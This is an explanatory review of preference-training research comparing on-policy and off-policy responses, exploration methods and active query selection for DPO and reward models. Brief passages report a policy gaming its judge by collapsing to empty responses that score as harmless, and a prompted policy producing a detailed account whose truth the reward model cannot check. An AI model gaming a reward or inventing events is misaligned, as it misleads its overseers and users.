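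The theorems of Kim, Song and their colleagues concern the policy's training, as do the theorems on exploration below. None of them proves whether on-policy queries fix class imbalance in an evaluator's training data.

### What if each round starts from the last?

A developer running several rounds might use the latest policy as the new reference, since it is better than the starting policy. Kim and colleagues warn that this can make the output collapse. Each round then applies the full effect of the reward again, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to

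π_0(y | x) · exp(K · r(x, y) / β)

where π_0 is the starting policy and r is the reward. In the ice example, each round multiplies the odds of the clear response by about 1,000. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, which is the target, then to 99.9% and then to 99.9999%. The policy ends up writing only the clear response, although the expert prefers the technical one in a third of comparisons. This does maximise the expected reward, so it is a failure only if the developer also wants the policy to preserve some variety.

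One remedy is to keep the starting policy as the reference. Another is to use the latest policy but subtract the reward already incorporated into it. Kim and colleagues tested the second on REBEL, a method that trains a policy to match differences in reward and uses the previous policy as the reference. REBEL's AlpacaEval2 win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With the correction, the win rate kept rising and reached 44.1%.

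The decline fits the prediction, but it is less than one point, and the table reports no measure of spread. The researchers also changed β between REBEL's early rounds, and win rates do not measure how varied the responses were.

### When the best response never appears

On-policy sampling can improve coverage only if the first batch contains something to learn from. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can otherwise fail for a very long time. In the paper's example, the starting policy rarely writes the better of two responses, and online DPO adds one comparison per round. For up to ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy it produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective.

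This comes to about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01, but only six when β is 0.05. Kim and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the result is alarming only near the bottom of that range, where the policy is freest to move away from its starting point.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which adds an *exploration bonus* to DPO. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy. For each response y from the starting policy, XPO adds α · log π(y | x) to the loss, where α is positive. Minimising the loss moves probability away from the starting policy's usual responses and toward ones it seldom writes. If these are bad, the expert's labels will correct the policy in later rounds.

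The number of labels XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling policy would cover all the others, even if the starting policy covers them badly. A sampler that wrote the two ice responses equally often would have a coverage coefficient of 2, compared with 1,000 for the starting policy. But the guarantee assumes training finds the lowest point of the new loss, and the bonus makes this harder.

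In a three-round experiment with a Llama-3-8B model, XPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval2 win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that separate runs can differ by three or four points, so these leads could be due to chance.

### Mixing in a fixed sample

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. Half of each batch is on-policy, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that the developer computes before training. They call this distribution a preferential G-optimal design, after a method that statisticians use to choose which experiments to run.

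The design minimises the largest remaining uncertainty about any response. For each prompt, the developer finds the mixture of responses that best reveals the effects of the features, then chooses how often to use each prompt. In the ice example, the developer would show the clear and technical responses equally often, so half of the pairs would be useful from the start.

Two rounds are enough. The fixed half of the first batch ensures that the updated policy covers the target well, and the on-policy half of the second batch makes the estimate accurate where it matters for the target. Each batch needs about dR²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, a bound that contains neither C(R) nor λ. This label count is not directly comparable with the earlier totals because the error is weighted by how much each feature varies under the target.

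This result weakens the case for purely on-policy sampling, since half the data are fixed in advance and the guarantee no longer depends on a lucky start. But the developer has to solve a separate problem for every prompt and know the features of every possible response, and no one can list every text a language model might write. Kim and colleagues did not include this sampler in their experiments.

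### Small departures from the policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with plain on-policy sampling. DPO corrects the policy according to the policy's error in predicting the expert's verdict, but the true objective depends on the policy's error in the reward gap. If the true gap is 1 and the policy implies 0, the predicted probability is off by 0.23. If the true gap is 4 and the policy implies 3, the reward error is the same, but the probability is off by only 0.03. DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs with large gaps.

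PILAF compensates by producing more of these pairs. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version of the policy pushed slightly further from the starting policy, and the other from a version pulled slightly back. To choose each next token, these versions use the scores

(1 + β) · h − β · h_0 and (1 − β) · h + β · h_0

where h and h_0 are the scores that the current and starting policies give to each possible token. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, both versions stay close to the current policy. In theory, a more exact form of this sampler makes the DPO update point in the same direction as an update on the true objective, apart from a small second-order error.

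Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model as the expert. They compared PILAF with plain on-policy sampling, with a sampler that picks the best and worst of eight responses by the policy's own implied reward, and with Xie and colleagues' sampler and modified loss. The table gives the average reward minus the penalty for drift, so higher values are better. The two columns come from separate experiments.

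| Sampler | New labels after each pass over the prompts | New labels at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Xie and colleagues | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

When the labels came after each pass, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and therefore fewer labels. Generating each pair with PILAF takes 1.5 times as much computation as with plain sampling. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the final policies, and the researchers have not tested the sampler with human judges.

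Xie and colleagues' method beat plain sampling in one experiment but performed worst in the other, so an exploration bonus may help or harm depending on how often new labels arrive. PILAF performed best in both, although it stays much closer to the current policy.

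## When do responses from other models teach the policy more than its own?

According to coverage theory, the best source of responses is the one that best represents the target policy. Early in training, that source may be another model rather than the policy being trained. But the policy then has to learn from text it would rarely write. Several research groups have compared the two sources by training the same policy on each.

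### Fresh samples and stale ones

Some of the clearest early evidence for on-policy data came from three artificial tasks in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In each task, a response's true reward depended only on its length. The researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used its scores of the policy's own samples to train the policy.

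- In Min Length, shorter responses were better, so the best ones were responses that the starting policy rarely wrote.
- In Mode Length, the best responses had the average length in the dataset, which the starting policy already wrote often.
- Skew Length again rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data had been cut to a random, usually short length. The reward model therefore learned mostly from responses unlike the policy's.

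The researchers varied how many responses the policy generated at a time but used 64 for each update. A policy that generated 64 at a time always learned from fresh samples. When it generated 256, the last of the four updates used samples from a policy three updates old. In Mode Length, the age of the samples made little difference. In Min Length, fresher samples led to shorter responses and faster progress, and in Skew Length their advantage in the reward model's scores was much larger. The researchers concluded that on-policy sampling matters most when the policy seldom writes the best responses.

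These runs compared fresh samples with stale ones from the same policy and did not include a stronger model, which might have supplied the good responses that the policy seldom wrote. Some reuse of old samples was also harmless. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples, eight updates on the same responses worked about as well as one.

### How much training has the policy already had?

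In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the policy's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from many models, from small open ones to GPT-4. They trained three policies with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of the two sources. In an on-policy round, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs.

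The table shows AlpacaEval2 win rates, adjusted for length like all the AlpacaEval2 figures that follow unless noted.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
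| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own responses in every comparison. At first, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback, but after one round on that dataset it gained far more from its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback throughout, and its first round on its own responses lowered its score. But its scores are so low that the differences may mean little, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs.

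Of the three policies, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, at Meta. The Zephyr used here was a Mistral-7B model trained only to imitate conversations, and Phi-2, a smaller model, had received similar training. Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A policy that does not yet fit people's preferences well first needs diverse pairs to learn them, and later needs high-quality pairs to refine its responses.

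In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide using a much stronger source, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five responses from the policy and five from Qwen, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst from each source. A Mistral-7B trained only with supervised fine-tuning did significantly better when it learned from Qwen's pairs than from its own. Zephyr was built on the same base model, so the two studies are not independent evidence about lightly trained models in general.

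Policies that had already had more training gained little or nothing from Qwen's responses. Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% with its own responses and 65.8% with Qwen's, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% and 46.9%. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the two sources gave nearly the same result.

Llama-3's own responses therefore led UltraFeedback's by about six points but Qwen's by only about one. One reason may be that Qwen's responses are better than UltraFeedback's mixture, although the two studies also used different reward models and numbers of samples.

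Which other model supplies the responses can matter more than whether the data is on-policy or off-policy. When Wang and colleagues took the responses from Athene-70B instead of Qwen, Gemma-2-9B reached 57.2%, about 11 points less than with its own responses. They do not report how good Athene's responses were or how much they differed from Gemma's, so the cause is unclear.

### Mathematics and creative writing

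A benchmark average can also hide differences between tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, using the same DPO loss. The same reward model chose the winners in both cases. The overall AlpacaEval2 scores were nearly equal, at 27.9% for UltraFeedback's responses and 27.3% for the model's own.

They then divided the benchmark's prompts by type. Training on its own responses gave the policy a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. Splitting the results by response length did not explain the pattern.

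The explanation might be that a policy that can already solve some mathematics problems needs to learn which of its own attempts are wrong, while in creative writing, other models may offer ideas or styles that it would not produce on its own. Li and Khashabi did not test this. Their evidence for the divide is also limited, because each category contains only a small part of AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts. The judge does not check responses against a known answer, so even the mathematics figures measure preference, not correctness.

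### Is closeness or quality more important?

Another model's responses are less likely under the policy than its own, and they may also be better or more varied. The two responses in a pair may also differ more in quality. Because these differences can occur together, comparing two sources cannot show which difference matters.

Wang and colleagues came closest to separating closeness from quality by creating two intermediate kinds of response. For the first, Qwen wrote only the opening few tokens and the policy finished the response. For the second, Qwen wrote a full response, which the policy then rewrote in its own style. They measured quality by the average score from a reward model. Their measure of closeness was based on the probability that the policy gives to each token, and it is usually above 0.9 for the policy's own samples and below 0.6 for another model's. The results for Gemma-2-9B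 were as follows:

| Training responses | Average reward | Closeness | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Qwen starts, policy finishes | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |
| Policy rewrites Qwen's response | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's own | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |

The first two kinds of response are about equally close to the policy, and the better ones produced a better policy. The last three have almost the same reward, and the win rate fell as the responses moved further from the policy. Quality and closeness to the policy therefore both seem to matter. For this policy, the higher quality of the rewritten responses was just enough to make up for their distance.

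A few opening tokens from another model were enough to change the policy's response. For example, the policy refused when prompted to describe a specific event, but when Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago", the policy continued with a detailed account. The reward model scored this account higher than the refusal, though the score does not show that the event was real.

The advantage of the shared responses may be somewhat overstated. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and prefix length for the shared responses, but for the policy's own responses they used settings recommended by earlier work. They also sampled the policy's part of the shared responses at a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. At the temperature used for ordinary on-policy samples, the shared responses gave a win rate of 70.6%.

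Good text can be useful even when the policy is unlikely to produce it. With a loss that gives less weight to responses that are unlikely under the policy, the rewritten responses raised the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 68.4% to 75.7%, the highest in the paper's comparisons. The rewritten text evidently contained something useful that training with ordinary DPO had not captured.

In a filtering experiment by Li and Khashabi, choosing the best of the responses that other models had already written was usually more useful than choosing those closest to the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, selected in one of four ways: by the total reward of both responses, by their probability under the policy, by the gap between their rewards, or by how dissimilar their texts were. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. The result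 comes from a chart for one policy, and even the closest of these responses may have been far from what that policy would write.

### Better winners or wider gaps?

Replacing the winner in a pair with a better response normally also widens the gap between winner and loser. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the two effects experimentally. The researchers started with Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and averaged the benchmark results over three training runs.

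In the first experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, the loser was always the worst response. As the winner improved from the second-worst response to the best, the AlpacaEval2 win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, changing the loser from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. This suggests that the winner matters more than the loser, but changing the winner also changed the gap in quality between them.

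They therefore built further datasets that held one property nearly constant. With a gap of about 3.5 reward points in both sets, better winners raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With a gap of about 1.4, they raised it from 21.3% to 28.4%. But when the winners were identical, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another set raised it by 0.8.

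Better winners helped this policy much more than wider gaps between winners and losers did. Some gap is still necessary, because the policy learns nothing from DPO if winners and losers have the same distribution. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had not yet been through preference training, so it may benefit more from better examples than a policy with more training would.

The researchers also argue that a policy is unlikely to become much better than the winners it learns from. If this were a strict limit, a weak policy would need winners from elsewhere. But a policy can exceed its average winner if it learns what distinguishes winners from losers and goes further in that direction. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, Llama-3 improved from 24.6% to 44.5% by learning only which of its own two responses was better.

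### Does variety help?

To test whether diversity explained Zephyr's early preference for UltraFeedback, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt and trained Zephyr on them. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like Zephyr's own, came from a single model. An automated judge preferred Llama-3's responses to UltraFeedback's winners in 58.8% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. The table shows how many points each source added to Zephyr's win rate.

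| Source of the pairs | From the starting policy | After a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's many models | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but added less than half as many points. So neither higher quality nor the fact that another model wrote the responses can explain why UltraFeedback worked so well at first. Sun and colleagues attribute its success to diversity.

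Their measure of diversity makes this hard to confirm. For each pair, they took the difference between the log-probabilities that the model being trained gives to the winner and the loser. This shows how differently the model treats the two responses but is a poor measure of variety across the whole dataset. UltraFeedback's two responses to a prompt usually come from models of different ability, so they probably also differ more in quality than two responses from Llama-3. That quality gap, rather than diversity, could explain the result. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the gap had only a small effect, which weakens this explanation, but it used a different policy.

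After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained about four points more in length-adjusted win rate from its own responses than from Llama-3's. Without the adjustment, the two sources produced almost identical win rates, 36.9% and 37.0%. The apparent advantage of responses closer to the policy therefore depends on adjusting for length.

Making the policy's own responses more varied is not an adequate substitute. When Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1 to 3, the average reward of its responses fell from −9.4 to −10.8 and the trained policy's win rate fell from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the policy for a different response each time did worse, with a win rate of 21.4%. Response quality fell in both cases, so the experiment shows that variety does not help when it lowers quality, but leaves open whether varied responses of equal quality would help.

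### Mixing the two sources

If the sources have different strengths, a mixture might combine those strengths. Li and Khashabi drew each pair with equal probability from the policy's own responses or an existing dataset, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They tested the mixture on two policies and two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

| Policy and dataset | Dataset's responses | Policy's own | Half of each |
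|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture won in all four settings. Its average on eight other benchmarks was also 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than that of the better single source. The abstract gives a mean AlpacaEval2 gain of 6.03 points over the two single sources, but this matches only the Tulu results. For Llama, the gain averages about 3 points. On AlpacaEval2, the mixture also scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than HyPO, which uses fresh samples only to limit the policy's drift.

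Equal shares worked best among the proportions tested on UltraFeedback. Dropping the worst 60% of UltraFeedback's pairs before mixing improved the policy further, which again suggests that the quality of the other models' responses matters.

Even a small on-policy share can help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, mixing in 10% on-policy data raised Tulu's AlpacaEval2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the existing winners were good. With poor winners, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. In the run with good winners, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, which fits the finding that on-policy data help with mathematics. But the same run's TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

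Raising the share to 20% made little further difference. The researchers did not go higher because earlier work, including the report on the Tülu 3 models, had linked heavy use of on-policy data to unstable training. Li and Khashabi found no clear relationship between the proportion and the variation in their results.

The order of the two kinds of data can matter as much as their proportions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, but only 22.2% with the order reversed. This may be partly because the first round on UltraFeedback improved the responses that Zephyr generated for the second. Sun and colleagues did not compare this sequence with training on a mixture from the start.

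### What if the stronger model always wins?

A developer with access to a stronger model might skip the expert and always prefer that model's response to the policy's. These labels would usually be right, but they would also teach the policy that everything the stronger model does more often than the policy is better.

A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows how far this can go. Suppose the winners for a prompt come from a distribution π_w and the losers, independently, from π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

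π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

Setting β to 0.1 raises the ratio in brackets to the tenth power, so even small differences between winners and losers have a large effect.

Suppose the stronger model begins 60% of its answers with "Great question!" and the policy begins 30% of its answers this way, although the phrase doesn't improve them. The odds of the phrase are 1.5 among winners and 0.43 among losers, a ratio of 3.5. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the formula multiplies the policy's odds of using the phrase by 3.5^10, or about 276,000. The policy would then use it in nearly every answer, far more often than the stronger model does. Training stops long before reaching this minimum, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

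The same amplification is useful when both responses come from one source and the expert decides which is better. The phrase is then about as common among losers as among winners, so the ratio mainly reflects what the expert values. Amplifying those preferences can make the policy's responses better than the winners it was trained on.

Probability can also move to responses that no label covers, as in the example from Song and colleagues. Even the winner can become less likely, since halving its probability and cutting the loser's to an eighth of its value lowers the DPO loss as much as doubling the winner's and halving the loser's. This could happen with any pair, but the risk seems greater when the policy would hardly ever write the winner itself.

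Sampling new losers from the policy throughout training removes the runaway effect. Once the policy uses the phrase in 60% of its answers, so do the losers, and the pressure stops. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that with fixed winners, fresh losers and a small β, the DPO update is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a penalty for drift. In experiments with Tulu, using UltraFeedback's best responses, this form of DPO had an AlpacaEval2 win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning. With OpenAssistant's best responses, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

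Both methods improved on the starting policy's 12.7%, so the pairing can work. But generating losers and comparing them with the winners added little to what imitation alone would have achieved. The pairing also needs many good winners to succeed. When Chen and colleagues always preferred the human response in their 3,000 seed examples, the policy got worse on every test.

Another model's responses may hurt the policy even when a reward model chooses among the responses. Wang and colleagues added one Qwen response to four of the policy's own and trained with the loss that gives less weight to unlikely responses. Gemma-2-9B scored 72.3% on AlpacaEval2, but Llama-3 scored only 36.1%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary DPO on its own responses. Much of that gap probably came from the loss, since Llama-3 scored only 37.4% with the same loss on responses that Qwen started and the policy finished.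 On Arena-Hard, however, the score was 16.4% with the added Qwen response and 26.7% with the jointly written responses, so the source of the responses mattered there.

### Choosing a source before training

Published training methods differ in when they introduce the policy's own responses. Sun and colleagues note that some, including the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, use them from the beginning, while others start with existing pairs. They report that, to improve reasoning, Qwen3's developers trained the model first on other models' responses and then on its own, though by supervised fine-tuning rather than on preference pairs.

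Sun and colleagues propose a test for deciding which source to use next. The policy writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and a preference model compares each response with two from the other source. If the preference model favors the other source in more than half of these comparisons, the developer trains on that source's pairs, and otherwise on the policy's own. They estimate that the test takes 3.2% as much computation as one pass of DPO training on UltraFeedback.

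Llama-3's responses won 62% of the comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across five models and three points in training for each, the test correctly predicted which source would give the better result in 14 of 15 cases, though many of the differences were small. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, which won 58% of the comparisons even though the model still gained more from UltraFeedback.

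The test measures which source writes better responses, not how diverse they are, so its success suggests that quality accounts for much of the pattern that Sun and colleagues explain by stages. The test could also give the wrong answer when the other source is a very strong model. Qwen's responses had a higher average reward than Gemma-2-9B's, so a developer using the test would probably have chosen them, yet Gemma learned more from its own responses.

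## Which of the policy's responses should the expert judge?

The developer can randomly choose which of the policy's responses the expert judges. This takes almost no effort and gives the evaluator a representative sample of what it will later score. The alternative, active learning, uses a model's features or predictions to find the responses whose labels should improve the evaluator most.

### Spreading the queries out

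Chen and colleagues tried k-center selection, which chooses responses so that no unlabelled one is far from a labelled one. The hope is that an evaluator can judge a response correctly if it has learned from a similar one. A language model's first hidden state turns each item x into a list of numbers, f(x), called its features. With X as the pool and k as the number of queries, the method looks for the set

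S = argmin over S′ ⊂ X with |S′| = k of [ max over i ∈ X of ( min over j ∈ S′ of ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖ ) ]

The innermost part is the distance from a response to the nearest chosen one. The maximum is this distance for the response that the chosen set covers worst, and the goal is to choose the set that makes it smallest.

Suppose six responses have a single feature each, with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the expert can judge only two. The best choice is 2 and 10, because every response is then within 2 of a judged one. Two random picks include the outlier only one time in three, and otherwise it is at least 6 away from the nearest judged response.

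Finding the best set is impractical for a large pool, so Chen and colleagues use a greedy method that keeps adding the response farthest from those already chosen. If it starts at 0, it adds 10 next, and the response at 4 is then 4 away from the nearest chosen one. This is twice the best possible distance, and the greedy method never exceeds that ratio.

Which responses the method picks depends on what the features describe. One version uses only the prompt, so all four answers about ice have identical features. Once the expert has judged one, the method moves on to other prompts. Chen and colleagues note that this version assumes scores depend mainly on the prompt. The other version uses the prompt and the response together, so it can pick two answers to the same prompt if they differ enough. This seems better suited to an evaluator that has to rank such answers.

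The table compares both versions against random queries. The figures are again changes, in percentage points, from the starting policies' scores, with standard deviations over nine runs.

| Test | Queries | Random | By prompt and response | By prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2 | 400 | +0.61 ± 0.53 | +0.54 ± 0.62 | +0.70 ± 0.40 |
| | 1,200 | +1.42 ± 0.50 | +0.99 ± 0.47 | +0.85 ± 0.56 |
| | 1,700 | +1.18 ± 0.57 | +1.24 ± 0.62 | +1.33 ± 0.56 |
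| | 4,800 | +0.86 ± 0.77 | +0.73 ± 0.76 | +0.82 ± 0.50 |
| MMLU 5-shot | 400 | −0.83 ± 0.39 | −0.04 ± 0.36 | −0.90 ± 0.62 |
| | 1,200 | +0.62 ± 0.56 | +1.02 ± 0.77 | +0.79 ± 0.46 |
| | 1,700 | +1.00 ± 0.25 | +1.38 ± 0.26 | +1.26 ± 0.55 |
| | 4,800 | +1.20 ± 0.60 | +1.54 ± 0.51 | +1.54 ± 0.14 |
| MMLU 0-shot | 400 | +0.19 ± 0.34 | +0.31 ± 0.23 | +0.02 ± 0.19 |
| | 1,200 | +0.35 ± 0.76 | +0.88 ± 0.55 | +0.35 ± 0.29 |
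| | 1,700 | +0.10 ± 0.81 | −0.07 ± 1.58 | +0.54 ± 0.53 |
| | 4,800 | −0.23 ± 1.73 | +0.22 ± 1.08 | +0.45 ± 0.45 |

Selection has the higher mean in 15 of the 24 comparisons, including seven of the eight on 5-shot MMLU. But the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap in all but one comparison, where selection only avoided a loss. Chen and colleagues recommend selecting by prompt and response when the budget is small and by prompt otherwise, but differences this small are weak evidence for that recommendation.

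The overlap may make selection look weaker than it is. On MMLU, most of the spread comes from differences between the three starting policies, which all the methods shared. Repeated DPO runs from the same starting policy differed by less than 0.2 points on average, so it is fairer to compare the methods one starting policy at a time. When Chen and colleagues did this for 5-shot MMLU, selection beat random queries only when the starting policy was good. For the weakest policy, it did about as well as random queries or worse. With only three policies, this pattern could be a coincidence.

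It is also unclear how selection would have helped, since it did not reliably lower the evaluator's loss on held-out judgements. However, these losses are not comparable, because each method's held-out set came from the same queries as its training data, so evaluators trained on selected responses were also tested on unusually varied ones. Testing all the methods on a single random set would have made the losses comparable.

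### Querying where the evaluator is uncertain

Unlike k-center selection, uncertainty-based selection uses the evaluator's predictions. The simplest rule is to query the pairs for which the evaluator gives each response a chance of winning closest to 50%. But two responses that mean the same thing also get 50%, and the expert's judgment of them teaches the evaluator very little.

To avoid such pairs, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a comparison of responses a and b that differ in one feature f, it is

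information = (f(a) − f(b))² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that a wins. Suppose the reward equals the feature. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.0025, a gap of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a gap of 6 gives 0.09. Near-duplicates are almost worthless, hopeless mismatches are a little better, and pairs with a moderate gap are best. With many features, the rule chooses a batch of pairs that provides information about all of them.

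Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models as the expert. The two rules based on Fisher information produced the evaluators that ranked responses best, and their results varied least. The researchers compared only evaluators, so the study does not show whether policies would have improved too.

The formula also assumes that the expert finds very unequal pairs easy to judge. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two items are so different that there is no common basis for comparing them. This is another reason to prefer pairs that differ moderately.

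An average prediction of 50% can also mean two things. Suppose ten evaluators all give a response a 50% chance of winning. They agree, so another verdict would probably change little. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a verdict would help decide which five are right. The variance of the predictions is zero in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

Asghari and colleagues select pairs by this variance. They attach 100 small networks to their reward model. For each prompt, they take 16 responses from the current policy and query the pair on which these networks disagree most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the networks disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

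### Random queries are hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection in online DPO on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the policy wrote several responses per prompt, and a judge labelled pairs chosen either at random or by a two-stage rule. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over the responses. From these prompts, it then takes the pairs on which the policy is most confident, which are those with the largest gap in the reward that the DPO policy implies.

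The judges were a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge supplied the training labels and measured how often the trained policy beat the starting one. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks served as a check for policies that scored well with the judge but lost other abilities.

Random selection had the higher mean win rate in 17 of 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of these settings, with standard deviations over three runs.

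| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
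| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

The exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With the Beaver judge, the figures for random selection are consistent with one run that collapsed, losing about 28 points of accuracy, and two that lost almost nothing. With non-random selection, no run collapsed. In the researchers' example of such a collapse, also from Gemma-2B and Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the judge's win rate for the policy had risen above 70% because an empty response is harmless.

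The researchers suggest that selection may stabilise training in fragile settings, but even this benefit is inconsistent. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B seems to have collapsed in one run with selection and in none with random pairs. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average whether pairs were selected or random.

Selection also made each cycle of querying and updating about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds on one GPU compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

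The researchers' explanation is that responses from the current policy are already informative and varied, so a random sample provides a good training signal. They add that modern pretrained models need little steering. This is a hypothesis, because they did not repeat the experiment with a less informative pool of responses. They acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

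### Where selection has worked

The strongest positive result for on-policy responses comes from Asghari and colleagues, who use the expert's verdicts to train a reward model. They then use that model to choose further pairs for the policy, so one well-chosen query can affect many updates. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by contrast, the selected pairs train the policy directly. Asghari and colleagues' rule also measures the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, whereas the two-stage rule uses the policy's entropy and implied reward.

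Only part of their tenfold saving in labels comes from selection. The fairer baseline for selection is their online version that queries two of the 16 responses at random. They report a large further gain over it, but show it only as a curve. They also extrapolate from runs with at most 200,000 labels to predict a thousandfold saving at a million. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters, so selection need not be as slow as it was in the DPO experiments.

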